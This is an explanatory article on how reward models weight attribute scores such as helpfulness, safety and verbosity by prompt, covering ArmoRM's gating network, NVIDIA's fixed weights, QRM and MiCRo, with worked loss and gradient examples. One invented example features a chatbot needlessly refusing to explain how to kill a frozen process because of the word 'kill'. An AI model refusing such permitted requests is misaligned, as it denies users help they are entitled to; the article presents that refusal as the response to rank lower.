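# Gating networks that weight reward attributes by prompt

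## Why might the weights on reward attributes need to change with the prompt?

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers train it to stand in for human judgement, since people cannot rate every response a chatbot produces during training. They mainly use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and rank candidate answers.

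Many reward models output a single number, but others output one for each named quality of the response, such as helpfulness, correctness or safety. A few of these add a gating network (a gate), a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs one weight per quality. The best documented open model with a gate is ArmoRM, from 2024.

### From preference pairs to a single number

Human judgement usually reaches a reward model in the form of preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, write in its plainest form:

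loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

Here R is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores, the chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual test is preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. RewardBench, a public benchmark, measures this on 2,985 pairs in four main categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

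A single reward score doesn't show which qualities of a response produced it. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ArmoRM, gives the hypothetical example of a reward model that bases 40% of a high score on helpfulness and 60% on length. Anyone who could see that split would know that the model favours long answers, and could correct it. This is why researchers are interested in attribute scores, which rate each named quality separately. A model can learn these from ratings of individual responses, without comparing pairs of responses.

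If one response is more correct and the other is clearer, their separate attribute scores don't determine which is better. Reinforcement learning also needs a single reward to maximise. The simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by a weight and add the results. For a preference pair, only the attribute gaps then matter, where a gap is the chosen response's score on an attribute minus the rejected response's score on it. The model ranks the pair correctly if the weighted sum of these gaps is positive.

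### Fixed weights in practice

The chipmaker NVIDIA published a well-documented example of fixed weighting, in which the same weights apply to every prompt. For Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 annotators rated pairs of responses to 10,681 prompts on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. The team then trained two reward models to predict the ratings, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 340 billion. For users who want a single reward, the model cards, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* and NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, recommend these weights:

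| Attribute | What it measures | Weight, 340B model | Weight, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall helpfulness of the response | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Correctness | All pertinent facts, without errors | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Consistency and clarity | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Complexity | Intellectual depth needed to write it | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail, relative to the request | −0.33 | −0.40 |

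In one example from the annotation guidelines, the prompt quotes a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No", and the other gives the same answer in a full sentence. Both score 4 for correctness and coherence. The short one gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for both complexity and verbosity, while the long one gets 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting the long answer's ratings from the short one's gives +1 for helpfulness, −1 for complexity and −2 for verbosity. With the weights of the 340B model, the total is 0.30 − 0.47 + 0.66 = 0.49, so the short answer gets the higher reward. More than half of the positive contribution comes from the negative weight on verbosity.

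Zhilin Wang and colleagues found these numbers through "a search for optimal weights". When they used the 70B model to train chatbots, they kept only its first three weights and dropped complexity and verbosity, because that combination best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. With only five weights and 2,985 pairs, overfitting is probably a minor worry. But the weights are a compromise across the prompts used in the search, and a different mixture of prompts could favour different weights. Even with this compromise, the 340B model reached 92.0% on RewardBench's four main categories and led the leaderboard in June 2024.

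### The argument for letting the weights vary

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues consider fixed coefficients too rigid because different prompts call for different weights. On prompts that could easily draw out an unsafe response, they want safety to carry a large weight, so that unsafe responses rank below safe ones. On mathematics problems, they want the attributes related to helpfulness to dominate. In a blog post on the same model, Wang, Xiong and colleagues call the safety score "almost useless" for mathematics. The paper's argument here is an intuition about how a reward model should behave, though the paper later reports higher accuracy with a gate than with fixed weights.

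An invented example shows when the intuition holds. It has two attributes, helpfulness and safety, each scored from 0 to 1, and two preference pairs.

In the first pair, someone asks how to disable a neighbour's burglar alarm. The chosen response declines, and it scores 0.6 lower on helpfulness and 0.5 higher on safety than the rejected response, which complies. Ranking this pair correctly requires 0.5 times the safety weight to exceed 0.6 times the helpfulness weight, so the safety weight must be more than 1.2 times the helpfulness weight.

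In the second pair, someone asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer. The chosen response explains how, while the rejected one refuses because of the word "kill". The gaps are (+0.3, −0.4), because the refusal scores as less helpful but safer. Now the safety weight must be less than 0.75 times the helpfulness weight.

No number is both above 1.2 and below 0.75, so no fixed pair of non-negative weights ranks both pairs correctly. Two different pairs of weights do the job, one for each prompt:

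| Prompt | Gaps (helpfulness, safety) | Total with weights (0.3, 0.7) | Total with weights (0.8, 0.2) | Total with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm | (−0.6, +0.5) | +0.17 | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| Frozen process | (+0.3, −0.4) | −0.19 | +0.16 | −0.05 |

The compromise weights in the last column rank both pairs incorrectly, as does any safety weight between 0.75 and 1.2 times the helpfulness weight. The condition that the weights are non-negative also matters, because weights of (−1, −1) would rank both pairs correctly by rewarding responses for being unhelpful and unsafe. ArmoRM's gate rules this out, since its weights are non-negative and sum to one.

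Something like the first pair occurs when developers train a chatbot directly on two goals. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) includes a case study in which a small language model, trained with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, is asked for harmful and sexually explicit material. The model refuses the explicit part but offers a milder romantic scene, which may still risk harmful content, according to the paper. This is one output from one model, but it shows how equal weights can fall short on a high-risk prompt.

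### Attribute scores already depend on the prompt

A serious objection is that the attribute scores already adapt to the prompt, because a reward model computes each one from the prompt and the response together. In the mathematics case, two answers to an algebra problem are normally equally safe. Safety may well be useless for comparing them, but their safety scores are nearly equal, so even a large weight on safety has little effect on the ranking. If the better answer leads by 0.4 on helpfulness, the safety-heavy weights (0.3, 0.7) still rank the pair correctly unless the safety score favours the worse answer by more than 0.17.

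A gate is needed only when the attributes conflict, with the chosen response ahead on one and behind on another, and when they conflict differently on different prompts. If the helpful answer about the frozen process had led by 0.6 instead of 0.3, the safety weight would only need to stay below 1.5 times the helpfulness weight, and a fixed ratio of 1.35 would work for both prompts.

Whether the weights need to change with the prompt depends largely on how the attributes are defined. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, annotators rate verbosity by comparing a response's length with what the user expects, so two responses of the same length can get different ratings if the prompts differ. If a model scored raw word count instead, the weight on that score would need to change between a yes-or-no question and a request for an essay. NVIDIA's verbosity score already reflects that difference,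 so its weight doesn't need to change for that reason.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale, and estimated how strongly various features of the text went with higher ratings. The strength varied with the request. Refusal or disclaimer language went with ratings about 2.1 points lower per standard deviation overall, but the penalty was about 1.2 points smaller in conversations on controversial topics than in ones where participants chose the subject freely. Length counted for more on controversial topics, and relevance to the prompt counted for less. So people do seem to weigh things differently from request to request, at least in this exploratory part of the analysis. But the features are simple properties of the text, such as word counts and stock phrases, and the same stock refusal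 can be more unhelpful in answer to one question than another. A good helpfulness score would account for some of that variation without any change in the weights.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which starts with attribute scores, provides better support for varying weights. People in the study chose between plans for repairing harm that a software agent had caused. The study then estimated how much each attribute, such as speed or comprehensiveness, raised the odds of a plan being chosen, and found contextual factors that reliably increased or decreased particular weights. A fast plan is fast in any scenario, so if speed matters more in some scenarios than in others, the difference has to appear in the weight. The setting is very different from ordinary chat, though.

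The safety gap of −0.4 in the frozen-process example may also be an error in the predicted score, perhaps because refusals tend to look safe. ArmoRM learns safety from ratings that count a response as either safe (1) or unsafe (0). The explanation and the needless refusal are both safe by that standard, so the true gap is zero, and a more accurate safety score would fix the problem as well as a gate would. If safety is instead a matter of degree, with a refusal carrying no risk and a useful answer carrying a little, the conflict is real and better scores will not remove it.

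Prediction errors also make the gate useful on mathematics prompts. Suppose the better of two equally safe answers leads by only 0.1 on helpfulness, and the safety score wrongly puts it 0.05 behind. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, the better answer loses by 0.005 (0.030 − 0.035). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it wins by 0.07 (0.08 − 0.01). Lowering the weight on an irrelevant attribute reduces the effect of its errors, which matters most when the two responses are close.

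NVIDIA's results support the objection. Safety is not one of the five HelpSteer2 attributes, and the data collection excluded unsafe content. Yet with fixed weights, the 340B and 70B models scored 91.5% and 92.8% on RewardBench's Safety category, which tests whether a model scores a refusal of an unsafe request above a response that complies. Zhilin Wang and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the models had learned an implicit link between helpfulness and safety. If so, the helpfulness score was already producing some of the effect that ArmoRM's argument attributes to a heavier safety weight.

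In the follow-up work, Zhilin Wang and colleagues trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, against 92.4% for the five-attribute model. The difference is small, and the order reversed on Chat-Hard, but the helpfulness-only model needed no weights. This result makes sense because the guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so annotators have already weighed the attributes with the prompt in front of them. NVIDIA's later Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward returns a single quality score, and the company has deprecated its hosted version of the five-attribute 340B model, according to the page for *nemotron-4-340b-reward*. But a single score brings back the original complaint about reward models, since nobody can tell from it whether a response won on correctness, safety or length.

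## How does a gating network turn a prompt into weights, and how is it trained?

ArmoRM keeps the attribute scores separate and combines them with a gate. The idea of a gate goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, a 1991 paper by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues. When one network is trained on several different subtasks, adjustments for one subtask interfere with the others, so the network learns slowly and generalises poorly. Jacobs and colleagues divided the work among several small networks, called experts, and added a gating network that takes the same input and outputs one proportion per expert.

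Their test was to identify which of four vowels was spoken from two frequency measurements, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary between vowels. Mixtures of four and eight experts needed 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the data on average, while two ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,209 and 2,435. All four models classified 90% of the test cases correctly. In every run with a mixture, the gate ended up giving practically all the weight to two or three experts.

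Jacobs and colleagues also warned against training on the blended output of all the experts, because each expert then learns to cancel the errors left by the others. ArmoRM's developers do train its gate on a blend, the weighted sum of the attribute scores, but they fix those scores first. This reduces the danger because the helpfulness score, for example, can't change to offset errors in the safety score. The gate can still learn weights that make the errors of different attributes offset each other, so a large weight doesn't prove that an attribute matters much on its own.

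The ArmoRM paper has "mixture of experts" in its title, and its experts are 19 attribute scores, each named after the ratings it learned to predict. The model computes all 19 scores for every response, and the gate weights them once per prompt. The term now usually refers to a different design, used in many large language models, where the experts are blocks of the network inside a layer. A router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) and skips the rest, which saves computation. The router and the experts learn together, and nobody decides in advance what each expert is for.

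### Nineteen scores from one frozen backbone

The backbone is the language model whose internal features feed both the attribute scores and the gate. ArmoRM uses Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues took the parameters from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Llama-3 8B reward model that some of them had helped train with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the features already carried information about which responses people prefer.

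To score a response, the backbone processes the prompt followed by the response. Its last layer produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear layer takes the hidden state at the end of the response and computes each attribute score as a weighted sum of those numbers. With 19 attributes, that makes 77,824 weights to learn. The training loss for one response is:

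loss = sum of (predicted score − rating)² over the attributes with a rating

The team kept the backbone frozen and trained only the linear layer. They could therefore compute the hidden states once, save them, and fit the layer on an ordinary processor with standard linear regression. The ratings came from eight datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
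| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a judge model |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

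HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, uses ratings from 0 to 4, while UltraFeedback uses ratings from 1 to 10. The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept similar attributes separate because the judges and the instructions differed, so there are two helpfulness scores, and HelpSteer's correctness is scored separately from UltraFeedback's truthfulness. About 200 people in the United States rated the HelpSteer responses, whereas GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback ones. Five of the 19 scores therefore predict GPT-4's ratings, and they reflect human judgement only as far as those ratings do.

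Most ratings are missing from the merged data, and the loss skips them. A HelpSteer response, for example, has ratings for 5 of the 19 attributes. Because the backbone is frozen, the weights for one attribute do not affect the error for another, so this stage amounts to 19 separate regressions, each fitted only to the data rated for that attribute. The safety regression is fitted only to BeaverTails, but ArmoRM also computes a safety score for algebra solutions and code. A low gate weight could suppress errors on such unfamiliar material.

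In ArmoRM's model card, Wang, Xiong and colleagues give one example of how close the predictions come. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a short list of words. Converted back to HelpSteer's scale, the predictions are:

| Attribute | Human rating | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 2.78 |
| Correctness | 3 | 2.86 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3.48 |
| Complexity | 2 | 1.38 |
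| Verbosity | 2 | 1.30 |

All five are too low, by up to 0.70 points, or 0.14 after rescaling. If the model scores both responses in a pair too low by the same amount, the error cancels out of the attribute gap, so only a difference between the two errors can change the ranking.

### From the prompt to the weights

The gate's input is the backbone's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which in the released model is the marker that closes the user's final message. In Llama-3, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the response can't affect the gate's input, and both responses in a preference pair get the same weights. The backbone already computes this hidden state when it scores the response, so the gate adds little computation.

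The gate itself has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A final layer then produces 19 numbers called logits, one per attribute, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into gate weights g:

g_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_19))

The weights are positive, sum to one, and depend only on the differences between logits. With two attributes, a safety logit 0.85 above the helpfulness logit gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3. If the helpfulness logit is instead 2.2 above the safety logit, helpfulness gets 0.9 and safety 0.1. The gate has about 6.3 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the backbone's.

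### The correction for verbosity

NVIDIA's fixed weights penalise long answers by giving verbosity a negative weight. A softmax gate can't do this, since it has no negative weights. That is a problem because, as Haoxiang Wang and colleagues report, most of the attribute scores correlate strongly with verbosity. Any mixture of them with non-negative weights would then tend to favour longer answers. The team's solution is to subtract some of the verbosity score from each attribute score before the gate weights are applied:

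r_i' = r_i − λ_i × r_verbose

Here r_i is the raw score for attribute i, r_verbose is the HelpSteer verbosity score, and λ_i sets the size of the deduction. If λ_i is 0.5, a response that scores 0.1 higher on verbosity loses an extra 0.05. The team chose each λ_i so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback.

For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the right λ is the covariance of r_i and r_verbose divided by the variance of r_verbose. The team used Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the responses on the two scores. That measure has no equally simple formula for λ, but a larger λ never raises the rank correlation, so a search can find the point where the correlation reaches zero. The correction makes no sense for the verbosity score itself, because removing the correlation would mean subtracting the entire score.

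Each λ is the same for every prompt, so the deduction for a given amount of verbosity is as large on a request for an essay as on a yes-or-no question, unless the gate shifts weight to attributes with a different λ. The zero correlation is an average over UltraFeedback and may not hold for other prompts and responses. Even on UltraFeedback, the final reward may still correlate with verbosity, because the gate weights the corrected scores differently from prompt to prompt. If longer answers in the data were sometimes better because they were more complete, the correction removes part of the credit they deserved.

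### A forward pass with two attributes

The final reward is the sum of the corrected scores, each multiplied by its gate weight:

R = g_1 × r_1' + g_2 × r_2' + … + g_19 × r_19'

An invented example with two attributes, helpfulness and safety, shows the calculation. Response A is fairly helpful, safe and moderately long. Response B is more helpful, but longer and much less safe. The value of λ is 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and verbosity has no gate weight.

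| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Raw safety | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
| Corrected safety | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14 |
| Reward with gate weights (0.3, 0.7) | 0.135 + 0.560 = 0.695 | 0.165 + 0.098 = 0.263 |
| Reward with gate weights (0.9, 0.1) | 0.405 + 0.080 = 0.485 | 0.495 + 0.014 = 0.509 |

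With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, A wins easily. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, B wins by 0.024. B wins only when the helpfulness weight is above 0.87, because its lead in corrected helpfulness is only 0.10, while A's lead in corrected safety is 0.66. The correction makes B's win much narrower. On the raw scores, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would put B ahead by 0.165.

Multiplying each raw score by its effective coefficient, meaning its total weight after the correction, and adding the results gives the same rewards. For helpfulness and safety, the effective coefficients are the gate weights. The verbosity coefficient is the sum of the deductions from both, so with gate weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it is −(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = −0.29. The reward for response A is then 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.90 − 0.29 × 0.50 = 0.695, as before. With gate weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the verbosity coefficient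 is −0.47. The verbosity penalty therefore varies with the prompt, even though the λ values are fixed.

In the model card's example about synonyms for "beautiful", Wang and colleagues print the effective coefficients with the largest magnitudes. The coefficient for verbosity is −0.109, although the gate weight behind it can't be negative, so anyone who inspects ArmoRM needs to know whether they are looking at effective coefficients or gate weights. The multipliers in the paper's architecture diagram, which are 0.8, 0.6, 0, 0 and −0.2 for the five HelpSteer attributes, can't be gate weights either, because one is negative and the positive ones sum to 1.4. They are only an illustration.

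### Training the gate on preference pairs

Nobody labels prompts with the correct weights, so the gate has to learn them from preference pairs, by adjusting the weights until the chosen responses get higher rewards than the rejected ones. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues used ten preference datasets with about a million pairs. The largest are UltraFeedback with 340,000 pairs, the Prometheus 2 collection with 200,000, and HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with 157,000. The others include 80,000 pairs from a dataset on step-by-step mathematical reasoning, 50,000 on code, and a smaller set on safety.

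The backbone and the linear layer stay frozen at this stage, so only the gate and one extra number change. That number is a scale, β, in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (R(chosen) − R(rejected)))

ArmoRM needs the scale β because its attribute scores lie roughly between 0 and 1 and the reward is a weighted average of the corrected scores, so rewards differ only slightly. Without β, a lead of 0.02 for the chosen response would give it a predicted chance of only 50.5% of being preferred, and even a lead of 1 would give 73%. The loss could never get close to zero, however well the gate ranked the pairs. The team started β at 100 and let training adjust it. At 100, a lead of 0.02 becomes 2, which gives a chance of 88%. A positive β changes how confident the prediction is, but not which response scores higher. Wang and colleagues wrote the loss without β in their earlier blog post.

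The gate was trained for 10,000 steps with 1,024 pairs per step, about 10 million pairs in total, so it went through the data roughly ten times. The optimiser was AdamW, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and then decayed. Training took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card because the hidden states were again saved in advance. That time excludes training the original reward model and running the 8-billion-parameter backbone on all the data.

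UltraFeedback supplies ArmoRM with the ratings for five attributes, the reference data for the verbosity correction, and about a third of the pairs that train the gate. Dataset builders make these pairs from UltraFeedback's own ratings, labelling a response as chosen if it has the higher overall score, or the higher average on the other four attributes. With perfect predictions and no verbosity correction, the gate could reproduce these labels using the same weights for every prompt. It would put all the weight on the overall score for the first rule, or a quarter on each of the other four attributes for the second. These pairs therefore do little to train the gate to vary its weights, except to compensate for prediction errors and for the correction. The evidence that different prompts need different weights has to come mainly from the other datasets, and from the contrast between datasets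 with different labelling rules.

### How a training step changes the weights

The effect of one preference pair on the gate follows from a short calculation. Let d_i be the gap on attribute i, measured on the corrected scores. The difference between the two rewards is the weighted gap:

D = g_1 × d_1 + g_2 × d_2 + … + g_19 × d_19

The predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is p = σ(βD), and the loss is −log p. The derivative of the loss with respect to D is:

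∂loss/∂D = −β(1 − p)

The next step is to find how D depends on a logit. Raising z_i increases g_i, but the softmax makes all the other weights shrink to keep the sum at one. The derivative of g_i with respect to its own logit is g_i(1 − g_i), while for any other weight g_j it is −g_j × g_i. Multiplying each of these by the corresponding gap and adding them up gives:

∂D/∂z_i = g_i × d_i − g_i × (g_1 × d_1 + … + g_19 × d_19) = g_i(d_i − D)

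The product of the two derivatives is the gradient on the logit:

∂loss/∂z_i = −β(1 − p) × g_i × (d_i − D)

Training moves each logit against its gradient. A logit rises when d_i is greater than D, meaning the attribute separates the chosen response from the rejected one better than the current mixture does. It falls when the attribute does worse than the mixture. These changes sum to zero across the attributes, so the logits can't all rise at once.

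Jacobs and colleagues described nearly the same rule for their experts in 1991. An expert's share of a case grows if its error is below the weighted average error and shrinks if its error is above that average. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the derivative for one simple version of the 1991 loss as the expert's weight times the difference between its squared error and that average. ArmoRM uses attribute gaps instead of errors. A gap has no target to match, so a larger gap in the right direction is always better. This favours attributes whose scores vary widely between responses, whether or not people care more about them.

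Suppose A is the chosen response in the earlier example. The corrected gaps are −0.10 for helpfulness and +0.66 for safety. The table below shows how the gradient depends on the gate weights when β is 100. The last column shows the upward push on the safety logit, which is the negative gradient. The push on the helpfulness logit is equal and opposite.

| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Weighted gap D | Predicted probability p | Loss | Push on safety logit |
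|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.999, 0.001) | −0.099 | 0.005% | 9.92 | 0.08 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | −0.024 | 8.3% | 2.49 | 6.27 |
| (0.85, 0.15) | +0.014 | 80.2% | 0.22 | 1.92 |
| (0.80, 0.20) | +0.052 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.07 |

At (0.90, 0.10), the model ranks the pair incorrectly and the push towards safety is strong. By (0.80, 0.20), the push has almost vanished because the factor 1 − p is close to zero. Training on this pair would therefore do little to move the gate to (0.3, 0.7), although those weights might look more sensible for a risky prompt. With β at 1, the push at (0.80, 0.20) would be only slightly smaller, at 0.06, but it would fade far more slowly as the safety weight grew. So β affects both how far the weights move and how confident the predictions are.

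The top row shows the effect of the factor g_i. The ranking is much worse there, but the push is about 80 times weaker than at (0.90, 0.10) because safety has almost no weight. An attribute whose weight is near zero therefore regains weight slowly, even on a pair where it would help. This matters mainly later in training, because an untrained gate normally starts with roughly equal weights, about 0.05 for each of 19 attributes.

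The calculation treats each prompt's logits as separately adjustable, but the gradient also updates the gate's hidden layers, which all prompts share. A correction for one prompt therefore shifts the weights for others with similar hidden states. The gate relies on these shared layers to handle prompts it has never seen, but they also mean that more numerous pairs with opposing gradients can outweigh a given pair. The released model divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which makes the gradient smaller without changing its sign.

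### Pairs that no weights can rank correctly

Because the gate weights are non-negative and sum to one, the weighted gap D is an average of the attribute gaps and lies between the smallest and the largest. If every corrected gap is negative, D is negative too, and the model ranks the pair incorrectly whatever the gate does. Fixing such a pair requires better attribute scores or a different correction.

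The verbosity correction can create these cases. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.10 higher on raw helpfulness and 0.02 higher on raw safety, but also 0.30 higher on verbosity. With the same values of λ as before, the corrected gaps are 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 and 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04, so the chosen response now scores lower on both attributes. The correction can also fix a pair that the raw scores rank wrongly. If the chosen response scores 0.05 lower on raw helpfulness and 0.02 lower on raw safety, but also 0.30 lower on verbosity, the corrected gaps are +0.10 and +0.04, and any gate weights rank the pair correctly.

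Pairs that the gate can't rank correctly with any weights still affect its training. For the pair with gaps of −0.05 on helpfulness and −0.04 on safety, the loss is 4.51 with equal weights and β at 100. Moving all the weight to safety would reduce it to 4.02. The gradient raises the safety logit because safety favours the wrong response by less than helpfulness does. A mislabelled pair can have the same effect, since swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every gap. Training can also reduce the loss on such pairs by lowering β, which makes every prediction less confident, including the correct ones.

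## What other designs make the weighting depend on the prompt?

ArmoRM's gate takes the prompt as input, weights 19 attribute scores, and is trained on preference pairs while everything else stays frozen. In other designs, some gates also take in the response or a description of the user, some mix probabilities or whole distributions instead of scores, and some are trained together with the scores or from task labels.

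In ArmoRM, each attribute score is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so a weighted sum of the scores has the same form. For any single prompt, ArmoRM therefore works like an ordinary reward model with one linear layer, and the gate sets that layer's weights. This makes the model's internals harder to analyse. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for such analysis, which normally looks for a single direction in the hidden state that corresponds to higher reward. In ArmoRM that direction changes with the prompt, so for some analyses the library uses the plain average of the 19 attribute directions instead.

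### Mixing distributions instead of single scores

The Quantile Reward Model (QRM), described by Dorka (2024) in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, uses the same frozen backbone, 19 attributes and verbosity penalties as ArmoRM. It predicts 19 quantiles per attribute, whereas ArmoRM predicts a single score that amounts to an estimate of the average rating. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the ratings should fall, so about a tenth of helpfulness ratings should be lower than the 0.10 quantile.

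Each quantile τ has its own linear layer, trained with a lopsided loss:

loss = τ × (rating − prediction), if the rating is above the prediction

loss = (1 − τ) × (prediction − rating), if the rating is below it

At τ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much per point as one that is too high, so the prediction settles where about 90% of the ratings lie below it. Dorka used the values 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95, which makes 361 linear layers in total. A softmax gate that takes only the prompt as input then combines the attributes, one quantile at a time:

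Q_mix(τ) = g_1 × Q_1(τ) + g_2 × Q_2(τ) + … + g_19 × Q_19(τ)

Here Q_m(τ) is the predicted quantile for attribute m, and g_m is the gate weight. The Bradley-Terry loss needs one number per response, so Dorka used the expected value of the combined distribution as the reward. Only the gate was trained at this stage.

An invented example with three quantiles shows what the distribution adds. The gate weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety.

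| | 0.25 quantile | 0.50 quantile | 0.75 quantile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, response A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness, response B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Safety, both responses | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Combined, response A | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Combined, response B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Both responses get a reward of 0.72, but B is riskier, with a lower quantile of 0.44 against A's 0.62. A developer who wants to avoid very poor responses can use that difference when training a language model, but the difference doesn't affect an ordinary ranking. The average of the combined quantiles equals the weighted average of the attribute averages (0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72), so when QRM outputs a single number, it has the same form as ArmoRM.

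Averaging the attributes' quantiles does not produce the mixture distribution Dorka describes, which could have several peaks where people's values conflict. If every helpfulness quantile is 0.2, every safety quantile is 0.8, and the weights are equal, then every combined quantile is 0.5. A mixture would instead put half the probability at 0.2 and half at 0.8. The final distribution therefore doesn't show conflict between attributes and can reflect only the spread within each one.

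It's also unclear how much of that spread comes from differences in values. GPT-4 produced the ratings for UltraFeedback's five attributes, so their spread can't show disagreement between people. For every attribute, some of the spread is variation that a linear layer can't predict from the hidden state. Dorka suggests training on raw, conflicting labels as future work, which would capture disagreement more directly.

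### Mixing probabilities instead of scores

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that the people who label preference pairs belong to groups with different tastes. Their model has one scoring head for each assumed group. Each head is a linear layer on a frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone and is trained on preference pairs without attribute names. The team used five heads for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR, a dataset in which each pair comes with a user's criterion.

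A small gate, which the paper calls a router, takes the prompt and outputs a weight f_k for each head. This weight stands for the probability that a label on this prompt came from group k. The predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred is:

P = f_1 × σ(d_1) + f_2 × σ(d_2) + … + f_K × σ(d_K)

Here d_k is the gap on head k's score, and K is the number of heads. The loss is −log P, averaged over the pairs. ArmoRM sums the weighted gaps and then applies σ once, while MiCRo applies σ to each gap and then sums the results.

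Converting the gaps to probabilities before adding them, rather than after, can change which response the model favours. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and gaps of +6 and −2. Adding the weighted gaps gives 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance for the chosen response. Adding the weighted probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.998 + 0.7 × 0.119 = 0.38, so the model favours the rejected response. In the second method, a head can't contribute more than its weight, however large its gap.

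This limit also affects how the gate learns. With p_k = σ(d_k), the upward push on head k's logit is f_k × (p_k − P) / P. The corresponding rule for ArmoRM favours attributes whose scores vary widely. In MiCRo, p_k can't exceed 1, so widening an already large gap adds little to the push.

The disadvantage is that a mixture of probabilities compares two responses without assigning a reward to either. For example, three equally weighted heads with strong preferences could rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA, and CAB. The mixture would then give a probability of about two thirds to each of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No set of three rewards can reproduce that cycle. To use such a model for reinforcement learning, a developer would need another way to combine the heads, such as a weighted sum of their scores.

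### Keeping one head from dominating

When the heads and the gate learn together, a small early lead can grow. A head with more weight gets more of the training signal, improves faster and attracts still more weight. MiCRo counters this with an extra term in the loss for each pair:

0.5 × (f_1 log f_1 + f_2 log f_2 + … + f_K log f_K)

The sum in brackets is the negative of the entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread, so the sum is lowest when all the weights are equal. With two heads, it is −0.69 for equal weights and −0.33 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Moving from equal weights to 0.9 and 0.1 therefore adds 0.18 to the loss, and the total loss falls only if the move reduces −log P by more than that.

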